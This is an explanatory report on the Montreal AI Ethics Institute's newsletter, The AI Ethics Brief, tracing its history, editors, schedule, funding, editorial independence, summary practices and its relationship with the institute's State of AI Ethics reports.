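# The AI Ethics Brief: the newsletter of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute

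## What is The AI Ethics Brief, and how did it develop?

The AI Ethics Brief is a free email newsletter about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI), a Canadian non-profit, has published it since 2020, first as a weekly digest of research papers and news articles and now as a fortnightly publication with longer commentary. By 27 October 2026, the institute had published 202 numbered editions and a few unnumbered special ones. In its first year, the newsletter was titled "AI Ethics", followed by a number. In this report, "the Brief" refers to the newsletter under all its names.

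AI ethics deals with the moral and social effects of AI, such as bias, surveillance and effects on labour, mostly from systems already in use. AI safety aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious accidents or escaping human control, and often concerns future systems. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. People in AI ethics and AI safety have long argued over which dangers should get attention, money and regulation first. The Brief comes from the ethics side, as its name suggests.

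### The Montreal meetups

Abhishek Gupta, the founder of MAIEI, came from India to study computer science at McGill University in Montreal and graduated in 2015. He worked as a software engineer at Ericsson and then as a machine learning engineer at Microsoft, where he also sat on an internal board for responsible AI. He later became Director for Responsible AI at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, and held that post until his death, according to MAIEI's *In Memoriam* (2024). He ran MAIEI alongside these jobs.

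His interest in ethics dates from 2017. Akif (2019), in *Exploring the ethical implications of AI*, a profile for McGill News, traced it to a United Nations summit called AI for Good. Gupta was then building a startup that used machine learning to predict how patients would respond to mental health treatment. He told Akif that he left the summit convinced that one startup could do only a little, and that the ethics of AI was the larger problem. (A Mo Akif, the name on the profile, also appears on MAIEI's production team in 2026.)

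The same year, Gupta began hosting free discussion evenings in Montreal. Participants read assigned texts beforehand, discussed them in small groups and then compared notes as a full group. Gupta disliked that public events on AI were mostly lectures, and he worried that the important debates were happening in private. By March 2019 the meetups had drawn more than 1,400 participants, and Akif described a high-school teacher and a university student arguing about self-driving cars with specialists finishing their doctorates. The evenings also contributed to policy. In November 2017 the draft Montreal Declaration for the Responsible Development of AI, a set of ethical guidelines, opened for public comment, and Gupta quickly organised seven meetings, one for each proposed principle.

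Renjie Butalid, the other founder, was associate director of McGill's Dobson Centre for Entrepreneurship when Gupta asked him in early 2017 for advice on funding this community. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Open Letter* (2024), Butalid recalled telling Gupta to build a startup organisation around the community and let the resources follow. Butalid registered the institute's web domain in May 2018, which MAIEI treats as its launch month. Gupta was the public face and did the research and writing, while Butalid handled operations, fundraising and partnerships in the background.

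### The first editions

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) sent out the first edition in about the second week of March 2020. This date is a fairly safe inference from the contents of the first three editions. The title of #1 lists relational ethics among its topics, and MAIEI posted its summary of a paper on that subject on 9 March. MAIEI introduced *AI Ethics #2* as the second weekly edition. It opens with the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic on 11 March, and two of its summaries were posted on the institute's website on 16 March. *AI Ethics #3* begins with MAIEI's submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, posted on 22 March. The three editions therefore fit a weekly sequence that starts around 9 March.

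Issue #1 appears to have been the first mailing. MAIEI titled it "Hello World!", the customary first output of a beginner's computer program. Akif's profile, written a year earlier, covers the meetups, a coming fellowship for ten researchers and a framework for evaluating mental health apps, but doesn't mention a newsletter. This is weak evidence, since a magazine writer could easily leave out a small mailing list, but no trace of one from 2019 has turned up.

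The new publication was linked to the meetups. One item in #2 summarises a talk by Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube employee, on how the site's recommendations came to favour extreme videos. MAIEI had set the same talk as required reading for a session on disinformation. The institute announced at the foot of the edition that it was avoiding physical events because of the virus. Subscribers could keep following the reading while the Montreal meetups stopped, though the first edition had probably gone out before the institute made that decision. Gupta later moved the meetups online.

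The Brief has been on Substack, a platform for email newsletters, since the earliest records of it, but its name and web address changed between late 2020 and April 2021. Gupta advertised it to a mailing list of internet researchers in an undated message, *AI Ethics newsletter by Montreal AI Ethics Institute*, which carries his Microsoft job title and links to a Substack address under the name "aiethics". The same address appears in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics* (2020), a book-length report from June of that year, and in the October volume by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020). By April 2021, in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report* (2021), the newsletter had its present name and an address under MAIEI's own domain. The old numbering continued after the change, and in 2024 MAIEI was still asking readers to pay through Substack.

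### From weekly to fortnightly

The yearly lists of posts on the Brief's website give a better picture of its frequency than its description of itself. The *Sitemap* for 2020 ends at #36 and the one for 2022 begins at #86, which leaves 49 numbers for 2021. The numbering continues without a gap through 2023 and 2024. The 2025 list stops at #178, but MAIEI published #181 on 6 January 2026, so #179 and #180 must belong to the last weeks of 2025.

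| Period | Editions | Count | Average days per edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, from March | #1–36 | 36 | 8 |
| 2021 (inferred) | #37–85 | 49 | 7 |
| 2022 | #86–115 | 30 | 12 |
| 2023 | #116–138 | 23 | 16 |
| 2024 | #139–154 | 16 | 13 until late June, then a long break |
| 2025 (last two inferred) | #155–180 | 26 | 14 |
| 2026, to 27 October | #181–202 | 22 | 14 |

The newsletter came out weekly in 2021. The number of editions fell by more than a third in 2022, and in 2023 subscribers received slightly less than one a fortnight. MAIEI still called it "weekly" in its greeting to subscribers until the middle of 2024. The Brief had already been fortnightly in practice for about two years under Gupta when Butalid began describing it that way.

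MAIEI gave no public reason for the slowdown. Its State of AI Ethics reports also stalled around the same time, with no new volume between the sixth, in February 2022, and November 2025. The institute was small and its founder had a full-time job elsewhere, so it may have had less time, but this is a guess.

### The break of 2024

*AI Ethics Brief #152*, the last edition the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) published in Gupta's lifetime, dates from late June 2024. It includes an article on Pope Francis's visit to the mid-June G7 summit in Italy and a note on an event that opened that year's Collision technology conference. Its lead essay, on outdated company rules that nobody abolishes, also appeared in Tech Policy Press in June, according to MAIEI's *Press* page. The edition contains no announcement of a pause, and in it MAIEI promised to feature the best reader response the following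 week.

More than five months passed before the next edition. Gupta died in his sleep in India on 30 September 2024, at the age of 31. The institute announced his death the next day, and that notice is the only item between #152 and #153 in the newsletter's list for that year. The break had already lasted about three months when he died, so his death explains why it went on so long but not why it began. Butalid's open letter does not mention the gap before his death.

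Butalid published the letter on 9 December. He had spent part of the intervening years on his own startup in digital assets and risk management, as he wrote a year later in the foreword to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics* (2025). Gupta's death brought him back to lead the institute. In the letter he admitted that closing the institute had at first seemed the simplest option. After talking to friends, advisers and the small team, he decided against it because he thought the work and the community were too important to give up. He promised a Brief every two weeks from 10 December and a memorial scholarship or seminar series at McGill. He also wanted the institute to have paid staff, researchers and funded projects, and he asked readers for paid subscriptions, donations and corporate sponsorship.

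The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) published #153 on 10 December 2024, as promised, and #154 on 23 December, according to the archive of *The AI Ethics Brief*. The newsletter has kept to its schedule with unusual regularity since then. Issue #181 appeared on 6 January 2026, exactly 26 fortnights after #155 on 7 January 2025, and #202 appeared another 21 fortnights later, on 27 October 2026. *The AI Ethics Brief #193* gives the publication time as every other Tuesday at 10 a.m. Eastern Time, and the largest departure from this in the spring and summer 2026 archives is a few posts dated Monday. On 10 November 2026, the next Tuesday in the sequence, MAIEI released the eighth State of AI Ethics report, and its homepage still showed #202 as the newest edition.

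The institute commemorated Gupta in the newsletter after the restart. In a special edition on 8 April 2025, it invited readers to a memorial gathering in Montreal on 10 April. On the first anniversary of his death, it devoted issue #174 to his work on sustainability, creative labour and global security.

### Readers and money

By its own count, MAIEI had more than 15,000 subscribers in December 2024 and more than 20,000 in November 2025. Butalid's target is 100,000. Subscriber counts for a free newsletter can be much higher than the number of people who open it.

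The Brief is free to read, and paying subscribers get nothing extra, so a paid subscription is effectively a recurring donation. In #152, MAIEI asked those who could afford it to become paying subscribers for the price of a couple of coffees, and compared the arrangement to Wikipedia's appeals for tips. Butalid and Wright (2026), in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 8)*, thank paid subscribers for keeping the newsletter free for everyone else. MAIEI also takes one-off donations, looks for corporate sponsors, and keeps a contributions policy on its website. The pages where it asks for money don't name any sponsors or show how much each source brings in.

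### Independence

When MAIEI launched the Brief, its founder, Gupta, worked in the industry it covers, as an engineer at Microsoft. Issue #2 includes a sympathetic summary of an ethics checklist that Microsoft researchers had drawn up with practitioners from a dozen companies. The item doesn't mention Gupta's employer, though one sentence would have been enough, so a subscriber who read only the newsletter would have missed the connection. He did disclose it elsewhere that month, when he signed MAIEI's submission to the privacy commissioner as founder of the institute and machine learning engineer at Microsoft.

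At BCG, Gupta advised clients on responsible AI and built programmes for them. Much of #152 is about the problems of such programmes: how staff game the metrics, why obsolete policies survive in large organisations, and what the people in charge can do about both. His job probably influenced the Brief's choice of subjects, even without any interference from BCG, because a writer who spends his working week on corporate programmes will find their problems interesting.

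The same edition reports on an evening about responsible AI that MAIEI hosted with IBM and Meta, its fellow members in the AI Alliance, an industry-backed group that favours open-source AI. A few paragraphs earlier, it summarises an article from The Atlantic on technology companies, including Meta, that push AI features on users. The summary includes a complaint that such companies train their models on media content without explicit permission, so co-hosting an event with Meta evidently did not keep criticism of the company out of the newsletter. The criticism has, if anything, become more direct under Butalid, and the subtitle of #196, from August 2026, criticises Anthropic and OpenAI by name. Butalid also has a business interest in AI, since his startup is in financial services, where he has described AI's effect as immediate.

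MAIEI sets out its safeguards on its *About* page. It puts nothing behind a paywall and licenses its material for anyone to adapt. It avoids clickbait headlines and software that tracks readers, does not sell their data, and pays for a privacy-friendly analytics service instead of using Google's free one. It argues that income from sponsored content and donations frees it from chasing clicks, so it can publish unglamorous material such as summaries of research papers.

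That is a good answer to the pressure that advertising puts on an online publication to attract and track as many readers as possible. Sponsorship brings a different pressure, and the values on the page include no rule for items about a company that is paying MAIEI or about the writer's employer. The page invites companies to sponsor the institute with the words "Partner with us to shape responsible AI governance", which offers them a part in the subject that the Brief reports on. Butalid's plan for paid staff will make the problem more pressing, because salaries need a steadier income than readers' tips are likely to provide.

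## What did an edition contain, and who wrote it?

Early editions of the Brief were long emails about other people's work. *AI Ethics #9*, from mid-May 2020, is typical. It has two research summaries (short plain-language accounts of academic papers), six article summaries, an older essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's blog, a guest post and a list of events.

### Edition #9

The opening note is mostly about MAIEI's own activities. The institute had just held the first of two online sessions on when and how researchers should publish risky findings. It ran the sessions with Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups. MAIEI asked readers to register for the second session, on 20 May, and to join one of five "learning communities", which were fortnightly study groups on disinformation, privacy, labour, the security of machine learning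 and complex systems.

The first research summary covers a paper by Denton and colleagues on diversity in the results an algorithm returns. Engineers usually measure this by sorting results into categories such as gender and race, which strips the categories of their social meaning. Denton and colleagues proposed asking people whether they feel represented, and choosing results with a determinantal point process, a probability model in which a set of items is more likely the more its members differ from each other. MAIEI used the term without explaining it, so readers who didn't know the mathematics had little chance of following the method. MAIEI did report Denton and colleagues' concern that people's judgements about representation are hard to collect reliably and in large numbers.

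Articles take up more of the edition than research. The summary of a Harvard Business Review piece on insurance is more than 500 words, longer than the summary of either paper. It explains that cyberattack insurance covers leaks of private data but mostly not bodily harm or property damage, so it would be little use to a company whose self-driving car hit a pedestrian. MAIEI borrowed a test from Wired for claims that AI could help against the coronavirus, which is whether leading epidemiologists endorse the tool and helped to build it. The other four articles are advice from Nature on spreading accurate science, an Aeon essay on reputation, a case for automating routine journalism, and an interview with Sabelo Mhlambi on Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy that puts community at the centre of what it means to be a person.

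The essay from the archive, by Audrey Balogh of McGill, disputes a comparison between robots and dogs as bearers of moral responsibility. In the guest post, Richard Socher and Stephan Zheng present the AI Economist, a simulation from their employer, Salesforce Research, in which software agents and a tax policy learn together so that researchers can look for better taxes. MAIEI added no outside assessment of the system. The institute's *Our Contributions Policy* (December 2020) denies funders any control over research summaries and newsletters. That rule is useful, but it doesn't address guests who write about their own company's product.

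### What a summary kept and left out

The second research summary in #9 covers *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), who asked 28 organisations how they protect machine-learning systems from deliberate attack. At each one they interviewed a developer and someone responsible for security. They write in the introduction that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools, but the figure in their results is 22 of 25, because three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of such attacks. The rest of the paper goes through the routines of ordinary software security, such as public registers of known weaknesses, and identifies what machine learning still lacks.

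MAIEI condensed this into about 330 words. It kept the two kinds of interviewee, the lack of tools, the advice to borrow from ordinary security, and cloud customers' habit of leaving security to the provider. It dropped every number, including the number of organisations. It also dropped the authors' warnings that their sample had no startups, leaned towards security-sensitive fields and came mostly from the United States and Europe.

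Without the numbers, readers couldn't tell that MAIEI was exaggerating when it wrote that most respondents worried about data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Ten organisations picked it as the attack that would hurt them most, which made it the most common answer but far from a majority. MAIEI added that respondents paid less attention to other attacks, such as those that use altered physical objects. But each organisation could pick only one attack, so a low count is poor evidence that respondents neglected the others, and Siva Kumar and colleagues write that the physical attacks resonated with the people they interviewed.

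MAIEI mixed its own views into the summary without marking them. It said that companies worry about privacy and stolen models because these dominate wider discussion, and that this leaves other weaknesses open. Neither point is in the paper, though its authors make a similar guess about poisoning, which they connect with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft suspended after such an attack. The remark that machine learning is the new software looks like MAIEI's opinion but comes from the paper's conclusion. The only judgment MAIEI openly makes is that the authors "make a strong case".

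All eight authors worked at Microsoft, Gupta's employer. As in #2, MAIEI didn't mention the connection. In its summary of the Aeon essay, also in #9, it advised readers to evaluate the agendas of people who spread information.

Subscribers who clicked through got a fuller account in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), from 14 May. It opens with the newsletter text as a "mini summary" and continues for more than a thousand words, including Tay, some limits of the study and most of the authors' proposals. It still omits the number of organisations and the name of the authors' employer, and it misnames the testing tool secml as "mlsec".

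### Who wrote the summaries

Both research summaries in #9 are unsigned. A week later, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *AI Ethics #10* credited one to an outsider, Victoria Heath, who managed communications at Creative Commons, the organisation behind the open licences of that name. Her paper came from the learning communities, so these study groups also supplied material for the newsletter. Staff signed their work too. Wright (2020), in *Teaching AI Ethics Using Science Fiction*, appears as "our researcher", with a philosophy affiliation at the University of Exeter.

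In its April 2021 report, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute thanked eight external writers of research summaries. The distinction between staff and volunteers was loose. Two of the eight had already appeared in *AI Ethics #29*, from autumn 2020, Erick Galinkin as the institute's researcher and Falaah Arif Khan as its artist-in-residence. By then some research summaries in the email had shrunk to one sentence and a link.

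By 2022 researchers were also summarising their own papers. In *Let Users Decide*, Pawelczyk (2022) summarised *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, a paper he co-wrote on algorithmic recourse, meaning advice on what someone rejected by an algorithm could change to get a better result. If a bank's model would approve a loan for an applicant who earned 500 dollars more, an applicant who managed only 450 more would still be rejected. Safer advice would aim well past the threshold, but would require a larger increase in income. The paper's method lets users choose how much risk of failure to accept in return for easier changes.

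An author is unlikely to misreport his own results, and he can explain a method that a generalist would not understand, as apparently happened with the determinantal point process in #9. The arrangement presumably also let a small institute cover more technical work than its staff could read. But an author has good reason to present his paper as new and important, and little reason to dwell on a weak sample or a rival method. The newsletter's summary of Pawelczyk's paper reads much like an abstract. In #10, MAIEI had summarised a paper by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt that criticises machine-learning researchers for inflated language and asks reviewers to look past it, but nobody does this for subscribers when a researcher summarises his own paper.

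The loss of distance may have mattered little, because MAIEI's own writers had seldom used theirs to criticise the papers they summarised. The summary of Siva Kumar's paper contains no criticism, although a careful outsider might have noticed the two different figures for organisations without tools. Signed summaries at least let readers see who wrote them. MAIEI's website names Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung above the 2023 summary of their study of how EU rules influence AI companies elsewhere. Outsiders also continued to contribute, including Angshuman Kaushik, a policy researcher who summarised NATO's AI strategy for MAIEI.

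### The format in 2022

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *AI Ethics Brief #112* went out in autumn 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It has five research summaries, and in three of them "we" means the paper's authors. The email text gives no names beside these summaries, so a subscriber could easily think "we" meant MAIEI. The edition also has two longer pieces, one of them in Spanish, an entry from MAIEI's dictionary of AI terms, and three article summaries. Gupta used the opening to invite readers in Dallas to coffee and to advertise two jobs on his team at BCG. MAIEI described both this edition and #107 as 37-minute reads. For #112, that figure can only be right if it includes the linked pieces.

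The article summaries now had three fixed parts: "What happened", "Why it matters" and "Between the lines". One summary covers TikTok's content moderators in Colombia, some of whom earned as little as £235 a month, compared with about £2,000 in Britain. Their employer, the contractor Teleperformance, had pressed workers to sign contracts that allowed cameras in their homes. The summary puts that detail under "Between the lines", though a reader might expect that part to give MAIEI's opinion.

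The template did allow an identifiable voice. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *AI Ethics Brief #107*, from earlier in 2022, Gupta discusses teams at Microsoft and Google that attack their own AI systems to find weaknesses. Unlike #9, this edition discloses the writer's connections to what he covers. Gupta calls Microsoft "my former employer" and says that a paper he recommends is his own work with a former colleague.

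### From digest to commentary

By 2025 the editors were writing mainly about events and policy. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The AI Ethics Brief #172* (2025), from early September, contains no summary of a research paper. It opens with "One Question We're Pondering", an essay on who does the practical work of responsible AI when no one is watching, which leads into the announcement of a new State of AI Ethics report. Two of the later items also involve the institute. One covers a Canadian conference where it took part in a panel, and the other covers a survey about which a journalist had quoted Butalid. In that survey, 34% of Canadians considered AI beneficial for society and 36% considered it harmful.

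News items now end with a paragraph labelled "MAIEI's Take and Why It Matters", so readers can tell report from opinion much more easily than in 2020. The opinions are also stronger. In #172 MAIEI reports that a minister had told the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI research, to concentrate on national security or risk losing its funding. MAIEI concludes that the institute has become, in effect, an arm of the government. The facts in the item show heavy pressure, but the conclusion treats the matter as settled when the funding had only been threatened.

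Issue #175, "When Consultation Becomes Theatre", is about the Canadian government's plans for a national AI strategy. The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy Task Force* describes a "30-day national sprint", announced in September 2025, in which experts from industry, universities and civil society would consult their networks. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) considered this inadequate. Several subscribers agreed in their comments, and one took the 30 days as a sign that the government had already made up its mind. MAIEI had long experience with public consultation, since issue #9 had advertised two public sessions on a single European Commission white paper.

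The Montreal AI Ethics Institute posts the editions under its collective name, while the columns that it runs beside them carry signatures:

- **AI Policy Corner** explains one law or policy at a time, or compares two. Students at Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL) write it, and GRAIL's *Our Policy Engagement* credits the team behind AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. Early subjects in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Insights & Perspectives* were a Turkish bill and Colorado's law on deepfakes. In November 2025, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *AI Policy Corner* carried a comparison of how OpenAI and Anthropic disclose their governance. In #172 the column describes a US executive order on AI in schools and observes that it promotes adoption and has little on risks.
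- **Recess** comes from students at Encode Canada, a youth organisation concerned with AI. In January 2026 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a McGill law student's piece on whether AI helps or harms legal education.
- **Tech Futures** is broader and more openly political, to judge by titles that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute displayed in 2026, such as "Introducing the Resist List" and "Crafting Participatory Tech Futures".

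Gupta wrote a column, Founder's Desk, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) was running by November 2022. Later columns had more writers, many of them students, and covered subjects closer to legislation than to computer science. MAIEI's *Our Editorial Stance on AI Tools in Submissions* (2025) gives guidelines on what help contributors can take from chatbots.

### The range of subjects

The edition titles roughly show how the subjects changed. This table counts numbered editions whose titles contain certain terms: "fair" or "bias" in any form; misinformation, disinformation, fake news or infodemic; regulation, governance or a particular law or order; and ChatGPT, large language models, foundation models or generative AI, or their abbreviations. A title can count in more than one column.

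| Year | Titles | Fairness or bias | False information | Regulation or governance | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 36 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 2022 | 30 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 2023 | 23 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| 2024 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 2025, to #178 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

False information was the most common subject in 2020, during the pandemic. The AI Ethics Brief also had titles that year on privacy, gig workers in Africa, the carbon footprint of machine learning and AI in the Global South. It was already covering language models before ChatGPT. Four titles in 2022, about one in eight, mentioned language models or foundation models, and more than half did in 2023.

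ChatGPT gave The AI Ethics Brief new examples of its old concerns. In 2023 the newsletter advertised items on fairness in generative models and AI art's effect on artists' livelihoods. In 2024 it turned to personal data leaking from ChatGPT and the electricity that generative AI uses. Its 2025 list returned to the environment with "AI's Material Reality" and to surveillance with "The Surveillance State's New Playbook".

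Titles are only a rough measure of content, because MAIEI chose a few items from each edition to attract readers. The title of #112 lists three pieces of research but omits the Colombian moderators and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, both of which the edition covers. The zeros for 2025 come mostly from the change in title style, since a title like "Beyond Declarations" can cover almost anything. The title of #172 mentions no technology beyond AI, but in that edition MAIEI wrote that the "ChatGPT paradigm" now dominates.

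## How did the newsletter and the State of AI Ethics reports feed each other?

The State of AI Ethics reports began as collections of what the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) had already sent to its subscribers. In the first volume, *The State of AI Ethics June 2020* (2020), MAIEI wrote that it had based the content on its weekly newsletter and other research at the institute. The volume reused material from edition #9, sent a few weeks earlier, and added to it.

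### From edition #9 to the first volume

Volume 1 includes both research summaries and all six article summaries from #9, sorted by subject. The paper on attacks against machine learning and the article on insurance are in a chapter on security. The Aeon essay on reputation is under disinformation, and the interview about Ubuntu is under the future of AI ethics. Volume 1 leaves out the issue's essay from the MAIEI archive and the guest post in which Salesforce researchers presented their AI Economist.

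The summaries of the insurance article and the reputation essay are word for word the same in the newsletter and the report. MAIEI even kept an aside in the insurance summary that invites readers to join its study group on machine learning security.

For the research summaries, however, Volume 1 appears to use the longer versions from MAIEI's website instead of the newsletter's digests. One sign is that the summary of the paper by Siva Kumar and colleagues misnames the testing tool secml as "mlsec", as the website did in May. The summary still omits the number of organisations in the study and repeats the doubtful point that respondents paid little attention to attacks with altered physical objects. MAIEI evidently didn't check the text against the paper in the few weeks it had.

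Denton and colleagues' paper on diversity in search results gained more from the extra space. The summary in Volume 1 is about twice as long as the one in #9. It begins with the profit motive of the companies that rank the results, which the newsletter had left out. It also explains the determinantal point process, if only in half a sentence. But then it brings in "triplet loss" without explaining it. (This is a training method that pulls similar items together and pushes dissimilar ones apart.)

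Volume 1 also overlaps with editions other than #9. It includes the paper on relational ethics from #1, and Chaslot's talk on YouTube and the article on Microsoft's ethics checklist from #2. The five topics in the title of #8 all have counterparts in the volume's contents, as do the five in the title of #10. A subscriber who had read every edition since March would have found little new in the volume apart from the longer research summaries, but other readers could use it to catch up on three months of the newsletter.

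### Six volumes in twenty months

MAIEI planned the reports as a quarterly series and nearly kept to that schedule for the first five. The contributor counts in this table leave out MAIEI's own staff and the volunteers who only summarised papers, except in Volume 6, where MAIEI thanked its collaborators as one group.

| Volume | Date | Main themes | Pages | Outside contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
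| 1 | June 2020 | Bias, disinformation, privacy, security, labour | About 120, plus sources | None |
| 2 | October 2020 | AI and society, disinformation, labour, privacy, risk | About 155 | Seven experts, who wrote remarks |
| 3 | January 2021 | Algorithmic injustice, discrimination, labour, misinformation, social media | More than 130 | At least twelve, three of them authors of a long essay |
| 4 | April 2021 | Ethical AI, fairness and justice, humans and technology, privacy | About 190 | Eight, including a historian and four people in "spotlights" |
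| 5 | July 2021 | Creativity, environment, geopolitics | About 200 | Eleven, five of them authors of a long essay |
| 6 | February 2022 | Privacy, bias, social media, design, law, trends | Nearly 300 | Three who introduced chapters and 19 other collaborators |

Outside experts first appeared in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics October 2020* (2020). Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, wrote the foreword, and six others opened or closed chapters, including a US diplomat, an MIT professor and the head of responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture. Their remarks were short, and Gupta wrote the openings for the remaining five of the nine chapters himself. But their names helped to advertise the report. *State of AI Ethics October 2020 Report* (Gupta, 2020), his announcement to a mailing list of internet researchers, listed the contributors' institutions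 before the topics.

Three months later the outside writing was much more substantial. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics January 2021* (2021) opens with "The Abuse and Misogynoir Playbook", a 20-page essay by Katlyn Turner, Danielle Wood and Catherine D'Ignazio of MIT. (Misogynoir is contempt for Black women.) Turner, Wood and D'Ignazio write that Google fired, discredited and tried to silence the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and they place her treatment in a longer history of tactics used against Black women. Unlike the collected summaries, the essay made an original argument about a current dispute.

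Volume 3 also had corporate supporters, including Borealis AI, the Royal Bank of Canada's research lab, and BCG's data science arm. Two people from BCG contributed, and the interim head of Borealis AI wrote the opening remarks on discrimination. MAIEI printed the supporters' names near the front, so readers could see the connection. But its contributions policy, then a month old, did not clearly cover opening remarks, where the supporters' people were writing.

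The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (spring 2021) opened with an essay by Edward Higgs, a historian at the University of Essex, on old attempts to read character from faces. One of his modern examples is a 2016 paper on software said to recognise criminals' faces. Critics replied that the software had only learned to detect smiles, because the criminals' pictures came from police records and the others from the web, where people had chosen cheerful photographs of themselves. In the same volume, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas summarised their own paper on AI policy, so MAIEI was letting researchers summarise their own work at least a year before Pawelczyk did.

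By the summer, the research summaries no longer came first. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021) began Volume 5 with about 50 pages of essays and interviews by its staff and community, in a new section called "What we're thinking". Gupta said that readers had asked for more of the institute's own views. The section includes four of his Founder's Desk pieces, over a year before the column appeared in #112. In one, he advises developers to list the points where a business goal conflicts with users' interests, as when endless scrolling brings in advertising money. A 24-page essay on race and quantum computing follows, with Turner again among the authors, and the first research summary is on page 85.

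### Back into the newsletter

MAIEI kept drawing on the Brief as the volumes grew. *AI Ethics #26* advertised items on the whiteness of AI, the frontiers of fairness, and ageing in an era of fake news, and Volume 3 contains papers on all three. It also contains two papers from #29, one on definitions of fairness and one on AI and labour in the Global South. The three topics in the title of *The AI Ethics Brief #51*, including a "digital twin" for managing disasters, reappear in Volume 5.

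Some material also came back to subscribers. "Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning" appeared in #8 and then in Volume 1 before #26 advertised it. "Warning Signs", a paper on privacy and security, was also in Volume 1 and was listed among the research summaries in #29. Counting items may therefore be a slightly misleading way to measure the institute's interests, because the same paper can appear in two editions and a volume.

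MAIEI also used each publication to advertise the other. The reports invited readers to subscribe to the newsletter, and at the end of Volume 6 Gupta recommended the Brief as a way to stay in touch until the next volume. The title of issue #55 of the Brief, a retrospective edition, begins with "State of AI Ethics". Judging by its number, the issue dates from about May 2021, shortly after Volume 4. MAIEI also held an online panel that month with four of the volume's contributors, so the title may refer to the panel rather than the report. MAIEI had held a similar event for Volume 2 in December 2020.

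### The volumes as evidence

On its website, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls the series a "historical record" of where AI actually stood, rather than where it stood according to press releases. The first six volumes are a useful record of what a small group of people read and thought worth passing on, which is narrower than a record of the field.

Researchers conducting a systematic review set search terms and inclusion rules in advance, so that another team can repeat the search and see what was left out. MAIEI gave no such rules in the introductions to its volumes. Gupta described the contents of Volume 1 as the developments that had caught the institute's attention, and he wrote in Volume 2 that it was not a comprehensive overview "by any means". In Volume 6, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2022) preferred pieces that went beyond what was most often covered. A subject's small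 share of that volume therefore doesn't show that researchers were neglecting it, since the editors may have skipped it because it was already widely covered.

Gupta's reading also strongly influenced the reports. He wrote the article summaries in Volumes 3 to 6, including about 85 in Volume 6. That volume's chapters on privacy and social media each have 13 article summaries and no research summary, so its coverage of those two subjects is a selection of journalism. The themes also changed with the editors' interests. Volume 5 has no chapter on privacy or bias, though both were still problems in July 2021.

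Two of MAIEI's guests pointed out gaps. In her foreword to Volume 2, Gal praised the reports for their attention to practice and for being free, but said their focus was mostly Western, like that of most work in AI ethics. Gupta made the same complaint about the field in his introduction. Higgs noticed that historians were largely missing from MAIEI's publications. MAIEI responded to some extent. Volume 5 has summaries on Mexico and the Middle East and notes from a meetup on Asia and the Pacific, and Volume 6 includes the series' first text in Spanish.

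A smaller problem is that some papers appear in two volumes. One on reporting the carbon footprint of machine learning is in Volumes 1 and 2, one on the ethics of algorithmic pricing is in Volumes 4 and 5, and one on AI as a strategic asset is in Volumes 5 and 6.

The volumes are better evidence of when people in AI ethics were discussing a topic. The June 2020 volume shows that they were already arguing over the privacy of contact-tracing apps in the first months of the pandemic. Volume 4 shows that they were discussing the social effects of large language models in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. A paper's presence in a volume proves that someone at MAIEI had noticed it by then, but its absence is weak evidence that no one had.

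### The gap from 2022 to 2025

MAIEI published no new volume for three years and nine months after Volume 6. It had not planned a pause. Gupta signed off in Volume 6 with "Until the next report", and on the last page MAIEI asked organisations to support upcoming quarterly editions. MAIEI's list of all the volumes gives no reason for the gap.

Gupta's death cannot have been the original cause, since no report had appeared for two and a half years by then. A change of job is more plausible. Volume 6 still describes him as an engineer at Microsoft, and he was at BCG later that year. A 300-page report that relied so heavily on one man's summaries would have been hard to repeat every three months in any case. This is conjecture, but it fits the newsletter's slowdown in the same year.

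MAIEI published more than 80 editions of the Brief during the gap between reports, so it still had material. OpenAI released ChatGPT about nine months into the gap, so MAIEI published no State of AI Ethics report in the years when generative AI took over the public debate. Readers have to go to the newsletter for MAIEI's view of that period.

### Volumes 7 and 8

When the series returned in November 2025 with Volume 7, MAIEI commissioned new pieces from practitioners, researchers, advocates and communities instead of collecting summaries of work published elsewhere, as it once had. It asked what was working and failing in practice, and where policy differed from people's experience. MAIEI dedicated the volume to Gupta.

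The newsletter's role also changed. In 2020 the Brief had supplied the text for the report, but by this time it contained few research summaries that MAIEI could have collected, and the report was supplying text for the Brief instead. MAIEI had announced the volume to subscribers in #172, two months before publication, and it presented parts of the finished report in later editions, such as #178.

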